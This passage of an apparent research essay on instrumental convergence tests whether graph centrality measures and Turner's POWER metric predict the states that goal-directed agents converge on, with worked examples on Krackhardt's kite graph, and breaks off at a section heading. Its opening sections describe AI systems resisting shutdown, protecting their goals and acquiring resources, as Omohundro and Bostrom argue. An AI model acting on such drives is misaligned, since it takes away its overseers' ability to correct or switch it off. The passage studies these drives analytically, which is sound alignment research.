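# Graph centrality measures as predictors of convergent instrumental targets

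## State graphs, centrality measures and convergent instrumental goals

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to share some intermediate goals. For example, people flying from the same city to Lima, Oslo and Nairobi all go to the airport first, so someone could predict that step without knowing a traveller's destination. The idea matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because a future system's intermediate goals might be predictable even if nobody knows its final goals with much confidence.

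Network science may offer a ready-made way to find convergent instrumental targets, the situations that agents with many different goals would bring about. It describes a system as a set of nodes and links and gives each node a score for its position, called its centrality. If the nodes stand for situations an agent could bring about, those with high centrality may be the convergent targets. Whether this works depends on which centrality measure one computes and on what it means for agents to converge on a situation.

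### Why different goals can lead to the same steps

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, protecting their own goals, self-protection and acquiring resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates the argument with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so actions that let this happen score very low against its goal, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. The conclusion is supposed to generalise because the reasoning doesn't really depend on chess.

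The argument assumes that the system behaves like a rational economic agent. Omohundro defended this assumption by arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources and let other agents exploit the system, so a system that can inspect and modify itself would have a reason to remove them. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards.

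Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the thesis that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chance of achieving the agent's goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies because it prevents trouble that would interfere with many other goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with plane tickets. Everyone on a plane has one, but it would be a mistake to conclude that passengers enjoy buying tickets and would gladly buy another.

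A step is convergent only if it beats the alternatives for most goals. Paying one seller $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get a traveller there, which is better than doing nothing, but it is not a convergent strategy if another seller charges $400. Even a convergent step is only a default, because an agent whose goal specifically excludes it will not take it, however many other goals it serves.

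Bostrom infers that a wide range of agents will pursue certain things from the claim that those things would help to realise a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and do not always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Thorstad also argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue such things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

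This objection limits what any network measure could show. A high score for a state might be evidence that the state is useful for many goals, but we can't infer from the score alone whether a particular agent will go there, let alone how much it would do to get there.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

A state graph is a network that describes an agent's options. Each node is a possible state of the world, including the agent, and each link is a change that the agent's actions can bring about. For example, a traveller who may be at home, at the airport or abroad, with or without a ticket, has six possible states. "At the airport with a ticket" and "at the airport without a ticket" are different nodes, and only the first has a link that leads abroad. The graph represents the ticket as the set of states in which the traveller has one, not as a node of its own. Money, a password or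 a server would be represented in the same way.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard mathematical version of this picture, the Markov decision process. The process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. When each action has only one possible result, the process reduces to a directed graph. In some states, the agent can stay put because one action leads back to the same state. In a terminal state, such as shutdown, every action leads back to the same state, so the agent can never leave.

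A goal enters as a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected sum of all the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. An optimal policy maximizes this value.

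The discount factor γ can change where an agent goes even when the graph and the goal stay the same. Suppose a neighbouring state gives a reward of 0.5 per step while the agent stays there, another state four steps away in a different direction gives 1 per step, and the states on the way give none. Going to the neighbouring state and staying there has a discounted return of 0.5γ/(1 − γ), and doing the same with the distant state has a return of γ⁴/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these are 4.5 and about 6.56, so the agent goes to the distant state. At γ = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.125, so it goes to the neighbouring one.

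Turner and colleagues call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps to achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it does so for a range of objectives. They point out that economists had a similar idea in turnpike theory, the study of how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Their measure, POWER, averages optimal value over many reward functions.

Thorstad's distinction looks a little different in this setting. A reward function has to contain everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so an agent that follows an optimal policy will not rob the bank if its reward function penalizes the states in which it has done so heavily enough. This leaves open which reward functions real agents have and whether they behave anything like agents following optimal policies.

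### What it means to converge on a state

Agents can converge on a state by passing through it, waiting at it or ending up there. Discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate these, and the airport example shows why they should be distinguished.

A waypoint is a state that the best routes to many different goals pass through. For example, an airport is a waypoint for travellers to Lima, Oslo and Nairobi, though none of them wants to stay there.

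A holding position is a state that is good to occupy before one's goal is known. For example, a courier who will learn at noon where to take a parcel may as well wait at the airport if every possible address is overseas. But if half of the addresses are best reached by train, the sensible place to wait might be a café between the airport and the station. The café is a good holding position but a poor waypoint, because no courier who already had an address would go out of the way to visit it.

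An end state is one where the agent finishes and stays. For example, Lima may be the end state for one traveller and Oslo for another. If agents can remain in any state and goals are as varied as the states, end states need not converge, since each goal can have its own. They converge when many goals happen to favour the same state, when agents are too short-sighted to travel far, or when the graph contains states that agents cannot leave.

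The classic examples of instrumental goals are of different kinds. Money that an agent earns for a known project is a waypoint, while money that it saves for unforeseen needs is a holding position. Self-preservation fits neither category very well, because the prediction is mainly that agents with many different goals will avoid the same end state, shutdown. A centrality measure that predicts one of these kinds does not necessarily predict the others, so each measure needs testing against waypoints, holding positions and end states separately.

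### Four ways to be central

Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, traces the application of centrality to human communication to Alex Bavelas, who suggested in 1948 that a person's position in a small group's communication network affects their influence on the group. Others soon applied the idea to other subjects. Freeman mentions a 1965 reconstruction of river transport in twelfth-century Russia, in which Moscow was already a major structural centre, long before it became a great city. By the 1970s centrality measures had multiplied, and Freeman complained that for many of them it was "difficult or impossible to discover what, if anything, they are measuring".

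His diagnosis started from the star, a network in which one node, the hub, is linked to every other node and there are no other links. Everyone agrees that the hub is the most central node. It has the most links, lies on the most shortest paths between other nodes, and has the smallest total distance to the rest. Each of these properties gives a different measure of centrality, but the star can't be used to distinguish the measures because the hub ranks first on all three.

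Brandes and Hildenbrand (2014), in *Smallest graphs with distinct singleton centers*, single out degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality as prototypical, because these four measures express distinct concepts and cover most of what researchers use.

Degree is the number of links a node has. With $a_{ik}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $k$ share a link and 0 otherwise, the degree of node $k$ is

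$$C_D(k)=\sum_i a_{ik}$$

Closeness is the inverse of the summed shortest distances from a node to all others, where $d(k,i)$ is the number of steps on a shortest path from $k$ to $i$:

$$C_C(k)=\frac{1}{\sum_i d(k,i)}$$

Software often multiplies closeness by the number of other nodes, so that a node one step from everything scores 1. Where links run one way only, the distance from a node can differ from the distance to it, and one has to choose which to use. For an agent deciding where to go next, the relevant distance is the one from its state. Decay centrality, a related measure, discounts each node by a factor of γ per step of distance.

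Betweenness depends on the shortest paths between other nodes. If $g_{ij}$ is the number of shortest paths between $i$ and $j$, and $g_{ij}(k)$ is the number of those that run through $k$, then

$$C_B(k)=\sum_{i<j}\frac{g_{ij}(k)}{g_{ij}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are both different from $k$. The fraction deals with ties. When two nodes have three equally short paths between them, a node on one of the three earns a third of a point. In a network of $n$ nodes the largest possible total is $(n-1)(n-2)/2$, the number of pairs that leave $k$ out, and Freeman proved that only the hub of a star attains it. Dividing by this maximum turns the count into a share. He read betweenness as a potential for control, since a person on the path between two others can withhold or distort what passes between them.

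Under eigenvector centrality a node ranks high when its neighbours rank high. The scores $x_k$ satisfy

$$\lambda x_k=\sum_i a_{ik}x_i$$

where λ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros. The definition looks circular, but a simple procedure leads to the answer in most networks. Give every node a score of 1, replace each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, and repeat. After the first round each score is the node's degree. After the tenth it is the number of ten-step walks that start at the node, where a walk may revisit nodes and go back over links. The proportions between the scores settle down as the rounds go on, and those settled proportions are the eigenvector centralities.

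### The kite

David Krackhardt, a researcher of social networks, introduced a ten-node network in 1990 to show that measures of centrality can disagree. The nodes were originally people, and NetworkX's *krackhardt_kite_graph*, a page in the documentation of a network-analysis library, gives their traditional names, from Andre and Beverley to Ike and Jane. The initials run from A to J, and the 18 links are:

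A–B, A–C, A–D, A–F, B–D, B–E, B–G, C–D, C–F, D–E, D–F, D–G, E–G, F–G, F–H, G–H, H–I, I–J.

Seven nodes, A to G, form a dense cluster with D in the middle. H is linked to F and G, and I and J extend from H in a chain, like the tail of a kite.

Let each letter stand for a state instead of a person. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move along one link in either direction. No state is terminal. Staying adds one action at every node and shortens no path, so it doesn't change any of the rankings. For eigenvector centrality, it raises λ by 1 and leaves the scores unchanged.

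NetworkX's *Krackhardt Centrality* page lists degree, closeness and betweenness for all ten nodes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the raw counts behind those figures and adds eigenvector scores, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. A lower summed distance means higher closeness.

| State | Links | Summed distance | Betweenness (out of 36 pairs) | Eigenvector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
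| D | 6 | 15 | 3.67 | 0.48 |
| F, G | 5 | 14 | 8.33 | 0.40 |
| A, B | 4 | 17 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| C, E | 3 | 18 | 0 | 0.29 |
| H | 3 | 15 | 14 | 0.20 |
| I | 2 | 21 | 8 | 0.05 |
| J | 1 | 29 | 0 | 0.01 |

D has the most links, but it is far from the tail. It reaches six states in one step, H in two, I in three and J in four, so its distances add up to 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15. F has only five neighbours, but it reaches B, E and I in two steps and J in three, for a total of 5 + 6 + 3 = 14. G is F's mirror image and has the same total. H has three neighbours and is two steps from each of the other six states, so its total is 3 + 12 = 15. D and H therefore tie on closeness, although they have almost nothing else in common.

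H has a betweenness of 14, out of the 36 pairs of states that exclude H. Removing H would split the network into two pieces, the seven states A to G and the two states I and J, so every path between the pieces goes through H. This accounts for 7 × 2 = 14 pairs. No other pair contributes, because I and J are neighbours, and a path through H between two states in A to G would have to go from F to H to G, or the reverse, when the direct link between F and G is one step shorter.

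D scores low on this measure despite its many links, because its neighbours are also linked to one another. For example, A and G are joined by three equally short paths, through B, D and F, so D gets a third of the credit for that pair. D is the only midpoint for just one pair, C and E, and its shares total 3⅔. State I has only two links but scores more than twice as high, because it lies between J and each of the eight other states.

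Eigenvector centrality gives D a high score and H a low one. After one round of the summing procedure, H has a score of 3, level with C and E. After the second, D has 24, C and E have 15, and H has only 12, since one of its three neighbours is the poorly connected I. The gap between H and the body widens as the scores settle, because long walks spend most of their time in the dense part of the network and the tail has few connections for them to follow.

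The kite only partly separates the measures. Degree and eigenvector centrality both rank D first, and F and G tie for first on closeness, which is why Brandes and Hildenbrand looked for the smallest graphs in which each measure has a single centre of its own. The measures still disagree more in the kite than in many real networks, where the four scores often correlate strongly. This correlation makes it hard to learn which measure predicts behaviour, because if agents in an experiment gather at a state that scores high on all four, the result cannot show which score was responsible. Telling the measures apart requires a graph like the kite, or a real system with a similar tail.

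An agent can reach more states in one step from D than from any other node. Its total distance to all other states is smallest from F or G, and any trip between the body and the tail of the graph passes through H. Since the measures are highest at different nodes, the question is which measure predicts the state that agents seek.

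## What each centrality measure assumes about an agent

Using a centrality measure to predict where agents go involves assuming something about the agents. Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, argued that centrality measures, or at least the popular readings of them, carry implicit assumptions about how traffic moves through a network. For example, some measures count only shortest paths, which apparently implies that traffic never takes a longer one. Borgatti classified flows by route and method of spread. Traffic may keep to shortest paths, take longer paths that never repeat a node, repeat nodes but not links, or wander without restriction. It may also reach all neighbours at once, pass from one neighbour to the next while leaving a copy behind, or move without leaving a copy.

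An agent moves through a state graph like a parcel, occupying one state at a time, whereas a rumour can be in many places at once. The agent's route depends on what it wants and how well it can steer.

*A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* describes Borgatti's approach in terms of how often traffic flows through a node and how long it takes to get there. For an agent, the frequency of traffic is relevant to waypoints. Travel time is relevant to holding positions, but with the direction reversed, because an agent waiting for a goal cares how long it will take to get from its present state to wherever the goal turns out to be.

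### Closeness: an agent that does not know its goal yet

Suppose that every action has a certain result and that the agent can stay in any state. One state $g$ is the goal. It pays a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there, and the other states pay nothing. The optimal policy is to take a shortest path to $g$ and stay. If $g$ is $d$ steps away, the first reward arrives after $d$ steps and another arrives at every step from then on, so the optimal value is

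$$V^*_g(s)=\gamma^{d}+\gamma^{d+1}+\gamma^{d+2}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{d(s,g)}}{1-\gamma}$$

Now suppose the agent is at $s$ and is about to learn which of the $n$ states is its goal, each being equally likely. Its expected value is the average of these terms:

$$\frac{1}{n(1-\gamma)}\left(1+\sum_{g\neq s}\gamma^{d(s,g)}\right)$$

The 1 covers the case in which the agent is already at its goal. That term and the factor in front are the same for every state, so the ranking of states depends only on the sum, which is decay centrality. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) credits the measure to a 2008 book by Jackson and motivates it with information or benefits that fade as they travel. Here the agent's own reward fades, and γ is the rate.

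When γ is small, a state two steps away counts for very little compared with a neighbour, and decay centrality is roughly γ times the degree. When γ is close to 1, $\gamma^d$ is approximately $1-(1-\gamma)d$. In a connected graph the sum is then approximately

$$(n-1)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{g\neq s}d(s,g)$$

which is largest where the summed distance is smallest. Closeness is therefore the right measure of a holding position for a far-sighted agent whose goal is equally likely to be any single state.

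Tsakas (2018), in *On Decay Centrality*, proved that in connected networks with two-way links, the nodes with the highest decay centrality all have maximum degree when the decay parameter is below some value, and all have maximum closeness when it is above some other value. To test intermediate values, he generated 10,000 random networks for each combination of size (10 to 200 nodes) and link density. In the vast majority, the node with the highest decay centrality had either maximum degree or maximum closeness at almost every value of the parameter.

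Much of this agreement is less informative than it sounds, because in random networks the same node often ranks first on both degree and closeness. With 50 nodes and a one-in-five chance of a link between any two, at least one node ranked first on both in 9,330 of 10,000 networks. In the networks where the two measures disagreed, Tsakas usually found that the top node on decay centrality switched once, from a maximum-degree node to a maximum-closeness node, as the decay parameter rose. A node outside both groups came first in at most about a tenth of cases. As a rule of thumb, he suggests choosing by degree when the parameter is below 0.5 and by closeness when it is above. In the sparsest networks he simulated, this rule selected one of the top three nodes on decay centrality with 95% probability.

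The kite has one switch of this kind. Counting the states at each distance from D and from F gives decay centralities of

$$D:\;6\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4\qquad\qquad F:\;5\gamma+3\gamma^2+\gamma^3$$

and the difference between them, D minus F, factorises as

$$\gamma-2\gamma^2+\gamma^4=\gamma(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma-\gamma^2)$$

This is positive when γ is below about 0.618, the value at which $\gamma^2+\gamma=1$, and negative above it. So the best place to wait is D for a short-sighted agent and F or its mirror image G for a far-sighted one.

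H is never the best place to wait. Its decay centrality is $3\gamma+6\gamma^2$, which is lower than F's by $\gamma(1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)$, a positive amount whenever $0<\gamma<1$. It is also lower than D's, although D and H tie on closeness. The other nine states are an average of 15/9 steps from each, but D's distances are more spread out, which raises its decay centrality. Having one goal a step nearer outweighs having another a step further away, because the second step to a goal reduces its discounted value more than the fourth does.

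| γ | D | F, G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | 3.38 | 3.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 7.60 | 7.66 | 7.56 | 6.45 |
| 0.99 | 8.85 | 8.86 | 8.85 | 8.71 |

The decay centralities in the table also show that position matters less, in relative terms, as agents become more far-sighted. At γ = 0.1, the score for D is more than five times the score for J. At γ = 0.99, even the end of the tail has over 98% of the best score, since a far-sighted agent can reach any node from any other and loses only a few steps. Closeness ranks the holding positions correctly in this limit, but a small penalty for moving to F could outweigh the benefit of being there.

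That conclusion depends on links that run both ways. If some moves are irreversible, some goals will be unreachable from some states, and an unreachable goal adds nothing to the sum. Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi note that as the parameter approaches 1, decay centrality measures the size of the node's component, the set of nodes connected to it. In a graph with one-way links, the same sum approaches the number of other states the agent can still reach. A very far-sighted agent would therefore wait wherever it can still reach the most states, and distance would only break ties. Closeness in its simplest form does not handle this case, because the distance to an unreachable state is infinite.

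### Betweenness: an agent on its way to a known goal

Suppose an agent's start and goal are chosen at random from the states other than $k$, and the agent takes a shortest path between them, chosen at random if there are several. The probability that it passes through $k$ is then the betweenness of $k$ divided by the number of pairs. *Betweenness Centrality*, a web page on the measure, lists the same assumptions for information in a social network, namely that every pair communicates with equal probability and that each message takes a shortest path, chosen at random if there are several.

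In the kite, an optimal traveller passes through H on 14/36 of its trips, or 39%, compared with 23% for each of F and G, 22% for I and 10% for D. H is the main waypoint at every discount factor because it lies on every trip between the body and the tail, but it is never the best holding position. For an agent waiting for its goal, only its own next trip matters, and that trip is slightly longer on average from H than from F.

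Betweenness assumes an agent that makes the whole journey, however long, and its calculation does not include the discount factor. When only one state gives a reward, the value $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$ is highest for the smallest $d$ at any γ, so short-sighted and far-sighted agents take the same routes. When several states give rewards, a short-sighted agent may settle for a modest one nearby and never make the longer trip through H.

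Ordinary betweenness also averages over starting points, which matters if we know where the agent is. An agent that starts at J always passes through I on the way to any other goal, and it passes through H on the way to seven of the eight possible goals other than H. An agent that starts at A most often passes through F (42% of its trips, compared with 25% for H). Source-specific betweenness gives separate values for each starting state. The ordinary measure suits someone who knows neither the agent's goal nor its starting state.

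The rule for ties matters less. *Two betweenness centrality measures based on Randomized Shortest Paths* (Kivimäki, Lebichot and colleagues, 2015) describes a variant called load centrality, in which the traveller picks at random at each fork rather than among complete routes. The paper reports that such variants give very similar rankings in practice. In the kite, the two rules give identical scores because no shortest trip has more than one fork.

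### Eigenvector centrality: an agent that counts routes

Closeness and betweenness both assume an agent that wants to be in a particular state. Eigenvector centrality has no obvious place for a goal. What it counts is walks. In a connected network that also contains a cycle of odd length, such as a triangle, the number of walks of length $n$ that start at $k$ is approximately

$$W_n(k)\approx C\,\lambda^n x_k$$

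for large $n$, where $x_k$ is the eigenvector centrality of $k$, λ is the growth factor from its definition and $C$ is the same for every node. Benzi and Klymko (2013), in *On the Limiting Behavior of Parameter-Dependent Network Centrality Measures*, state the result as a share: the eigenvector centrality of a node gives the limiting percentage of all very long walks that start there.

In the kite, each extra step multiplies the number of walks by roughly λ, which is about 4.31. If the agent must move at every step, there are 2,962,380 ten-step walks from D, 1,206,312 from H and 68,804 from J. An agent would rank the states in this order if it valued each one by the number of futures open from it and counted two futures as different whenever they differed at any step.

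An agent with a goal has little apparent reason to do this, since most of those futures consist of moving back and forth among the same few states. A large count also doesn't guarantee that the agent has alternatives if something breaks. All 68,804 walks from J begin with the move to I, so removing that one link would eliminate them all.

Benzi and Klymko help to place the measure among the others. They study a family of scores that add up walks of every length and give less weight to longer ones. The simplest member is Katz centrality, which multiplies the weight by a factor α for each step:

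$$K_i(\alpha)=1+\alpha W_1(i)+\alpha^2W_2(i)+\alpha^3W_3(i)+\dots$$

The ranking approaches the ranking by degree as α approaches 0, because one-step walks dominate, and the ranking by eigenvector centrality as α approaches 1/λ, because very long walks dominate. Beyond 1/λ the sum is infinite, since the number of walks grows with length faster than the discount shrinks their weight. In the kite, 1/λ is about 0.23, so an agent that counted walks at an ordinary discount factor such as 0.9 would assign an infinite value to every state.

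Decay centrality and Katz centrality both rank states by degree when an agent looks only one step ahead, because it sees only neighbours. This shared starting point may be why degree is often a passable predictor when the kind of agent is unknown. As the agent looks further ahead, decay centrality, which counts destinations, approaches closeness, while Katz centrality, which counts routes, approaches eigenvector centrality. Benzi and Klymko add that rankings approach the eigenvector limit quickly when there is a large gap between the network's two largest eigenvalues. In such a network, route-counting agents with quite different horizons would agree about the best states.

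There is also an agent whose movements, and not just its valuations, follow eigenvector centrality. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, compared two ways of moving at random. The ordinary random walker chooses each neighbour with equal probability. In the long run it spends time in each node in proportion to its degree. The maximal-entropy walker moves from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ with probability

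$$P_{ij}=\frac{x_j}{\lambda x_i}$$

When we multiply these probabilities along a walk, the scores of the intermediate nodes cancel, so all walks of the same length between the same two endpoints are equally likely. This makes the trajectory as a whole as random as possible. If we scale the scores so that their squares sum to 1, the long-run share of time in node $i$ is $x_i^2$. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010) explains that the ordinary walk maximises entropy locally, at each choice of neighbour, while this one maximises it globally.

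In the kite, an ordinary walker at H enters the tail a third of the time, while a maximal-entropy walker enters it about 6% of the time because so few paths continue from there. In the long run, the ordinary walker spends 17% of its time in H, I and J together, while the maximal-entropy walker spends about 4% there and 23% in D alone.

Small irregularities can have much larger effects in big networks. Burda and colleagues took a square grid of 40 by 40 nodes, joined at the edges so that it had no boundary, and removed up to a tenth of the links at random. This had little effect on the ordinary walker, which spent three quarters as much time at a node that had lost one of its four links as at an intact one. But the maximal-entropy walker concentrated in one nearly circular region with few missing links. If a state graph had this structure, eigenvector centrality would be highest in that region,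 even though its states are neither on the way to anything in particular nor unusually close to everything else.

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, provides a way to describe this walker as an agent with preferences. His agent has a default way of moving at random and pays to depart from it. At each step it incurs a cost $q(i)$ for being in state $i$, plus a control cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its chosen move probabilities and the default ones, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let $v(i)$ be the optimal cost function and write $z(i)=e^{-v(i)}$. The equation for optimal behaviour normally contains a minimum over actions and is awkward to solve. Under this cost it becomes linear. For an agent that minimises its average cost per step, it is

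$$\mu\,z(i)=e^{-q(i)}\sum_j p_{ij}\,z(j)$$

where $p_{ij}$ are the default probabilities and μ is the largest eigenvalue of the system.

To get eigenvector centrality from this, let the default be the ordinary random walk, so that $p_{ij}=a_{ij}/k_i$ with $k_i$ the degree of $i$, and let the state cost be $q(i)=c-\ln k_i$ for a constant $c$ large enough to keep it from going negative. The factor $e^{-q(i)}$ then cancels the division by degree, and what remains is

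$$\mu\,z(i)=e^{-c}\sum_j a_{ij}\,z(j)$$

This is the equation that defines eigenvector centrality, and the agent's optimal moves are those of the maximal-entropy walk.

The state cost has a simple interpretation, even though it looks contrived. For an agent with $k$ neighbours, the control cost is $\ln k$ minus the entropy of its own choice. Adding the state cost leaves $c$ minus the entropy, so the agent tries only to keep its moves as varied as possible in the long run. If every state had the same cost, the agent would have no reason to deviate from the ordinary random walk. Then $z$ would be the same everywhere, and no state would be better than another.

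So eigenvector centrality is the right predictor for an agent that values variety for its own sake, but only if the agent's choices are essentially unconstrained. Bušić and Meyn (2018) point out this requirement in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*. Todorov's agent meets it because it can set the probability of every possible move. When some of the randomness comes from nature, the agent can't do this, and the simple eigenvector solution may no longer hold.

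### What changes as the agent gets better at steering

Closeness and betweenness assume an agent that always takes a shortest path. An agent at the other extreme follows a fixed policy regardless of its goal. Turner and colleagues show that under any policy, even a random one, and from any starting state, the expected discounted visits to all states add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is because the agent is in exactly one state at each time $t$, and that visit adds $\gamma^t$ to the total.

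If only the goal pays a reward, and it pays 1 per step, the value of the policy equals the discounted visits to the goal. Averaging over $n$ equally likely goals gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_g V^{\pi}_g(s)=\frac{1}{n(1-\gamma)}$$

The right-hand side contains neither the starting state nor the policy. In the kite at γ = 0.9, the average is exactly 1 from every state. An agent that heads straight for its goal instead averages 8.66 from F and 7.45 from J, so one starting state is better than another only for an agent that can use it to reach its goal.

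Suppose an agent learns its goal and follows the optimal policy with probability $p$, and otherwise follows a routine that ignores the goal. The advantage of F over J is then 1.21 times $p$. An observer who ranks the states by closeness would order them correctly for any $p$ above zero, but would greatly overestimate how much an agent with a low $p$ would gain by moving from J to F.

A random walker spends a sixth of its time in D and only a thirty-sixth in J, although the two states are equally good for it. Agents may therefore gather in the same state without it being instrumentally useful to any of them. Visit counts in an experiment with weak agents could easily reflect this, which would look like convergence on a high-degree state.

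Between the random walker and the optimal traveller there is a continuous range. Kivimäki and colleagues describe it with randomised shortest paths. Their traveller goes from a start to a goal and stops there. The probability of each possible route is proportional to

$$P_{\text{ref}}(\text{route})\;e^{-\beta\,\text{cost(route)}}$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a random walker would take the route and β sets how strongly the traveller avoids cost. Among all travellers whose routes differ from the random walker's by a given amount of relative entropy, this one has the lowest expected cost.

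For a trip from F to I in the kite, where every step has length 1, the direct route is F–H–I. The detour F–G–H–I adds one step and one random choice among G's five neighbours, so it is $e^{-\beta}/5$ times as likely as the direct route. This ratio is 20% at β = 0 and under 3% at β = 2, and it falls faster with β for longer detours.

When every step has the same cost, this traveller is also Todorov's agent, with a cost of β for each step until it reaches the goal. Todorov proved that the optimal cost divided by β approaches the length of the shortest path as β grows. In his example graph, with β set to 50, rounding this ratio gave the exact path lengths.

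At β near 0, the expected number of visits to each state, summed over all trips, is proportional to its degree, at least in a network with two-way links. D then gets twice as many visits as H. At large β, the visit counts approach a measure closely related to betweenness, and H overtakes D. The busiest state therefore depends on how well the agents navigate, even when the graph and goals stay the same. At every β, travellers must pass through H to get between the body and the tail, so H always serves at least 14 pairs. An optimal traveller, however, does not need most of the visits that a clumsy one makes to D.

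Real networks can show a third pattern at intermediate values of β. Kivimäki and colleagues applied the method to the streets of Midtown and Lower Manhattan, with intersections as nodes and street lengths as costs. For shortest-path travellers, the most important street is Broadway, which cuts diagonally across the grid. As β falls, the highest scores move to the FDR Drive on the eastern shore, where two large residential complexes leave few other streets. A traveller that navigates imperfectly often misses shortcuts but still ends up on roads that have few alternatives. When β is near 0, only the number of streets at each intersection matters.

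They found something similar in artificial networks of 360 nodes, each with three communities, one of them between the other two. In averages over 200 networks, intermediate values of β often ranked members of the middle community higher than either extreme did. In small graphs, including some that Brandes and Hildenbrand had designed to separate the measures, intermediate values gave essentially the same rankings as the extremes. The kite is therefore probably too small to show what moderately skilled agents would do in a large state graph. Computing the scores for a large graph is also difficult, because the method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every state.

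At the random end of the range, the measure depends on whether one counts every step or only net progress. Newman (2003), in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, objected that ordinary betweenness assumes information spreads only along shortest paths. He proposed a random-walk version in which a step across a link and a step back cancel out, so only net progress through a node counts. This is closer to the idea of a waypoint, since an agent that moves back and forth next to a state is not really passing through it. Kivimäki and colleagues' second measure also uses net flows and approaches Newman's as β falls to 0. On the Manhattan map, Newman's measure still ranks the FDR Drive high but gives less prominence to Broadway. *Absorbing Random Walks Interpolating Between Centrality Measures on Complex Networks* (2019) builds another family of walks, which runs from the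 ordinary versions of closeness and betweenness to random-walk versions of both. There is more than one way to model partial skill, and different models may rank the states in the middle differently.

A low β also does not necessarily mean that an agent is incapable. Kivimäki and colleagues mention travellers that do not know the best way and travellers that want their route to be secret or unpredictable, and the same formula describes both. An agent that deliberately avoids the obvious route will have visits like a poor navigator's, except at states such as H, where there is no other way through.

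## Average optimal value and where optimal agents go

The calculations so far assumed that the agent had a single rewarding state or preferred variety. Most goals are more complicated. A courier might prefer Oslo to Lima, mildly dislike airports and hardly care which hotel to sleep in. Turner and colleagues account for such goals by studying what holds on average over many reward functions. Their two central quantities are POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is in a given state, and optimality probability, which measures how often an optimal agent takes a given action. Optimal agents do not always go where POWER is highest, and the exceptions help to show what each centrality measure can predict.

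### Average optimal value

Averaging the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ of a state $s$ over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions shows how well agents do from $s$ when nobody knows their goal. POWER is this average with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The first adjustment subtracts the present state's reward, $R(s)$. The agent collects this reward whatever it does next, so the reward does not reflect its control over the future.

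The second adjustment is the factor in front, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. An agent's discounted visits total $1/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and average optimal value tends to grow with it. The visits after the first total $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor turns them into weights that sum to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent gets from its next step onwards, with earlier steps counting for more.

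Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of a dead end is 1/2. Now suppose the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there. It will choose the better of the two, and the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of its starting state is 2/3.

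If the agent can visit the second state but has to come straight back, its POWER is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

because it has a choice between the two states only on every other step. For a far-sighted agent this is about 7/12, which lies halfway between the other two values.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves bounds on POWER for independent rewards of this kind. POWER is never lower than the average reward, and for γ strictly between 0 and 1 it equals the average only when the agent has no choices at all. Every state in a one-way ring of a hundred states therefore has a POWER of 1/2, the same as a dead end. The upper bound is the expected value of the highest reward among all states. A state attains this bound only if the agent can reach every state from there in one step with certainty and stay in any of them.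 The hub of Freeman's star meets this condition if agents can stay in every state, so POWER ranks the hub first, as the standard centrality measures do.

### Diminishing returns to options

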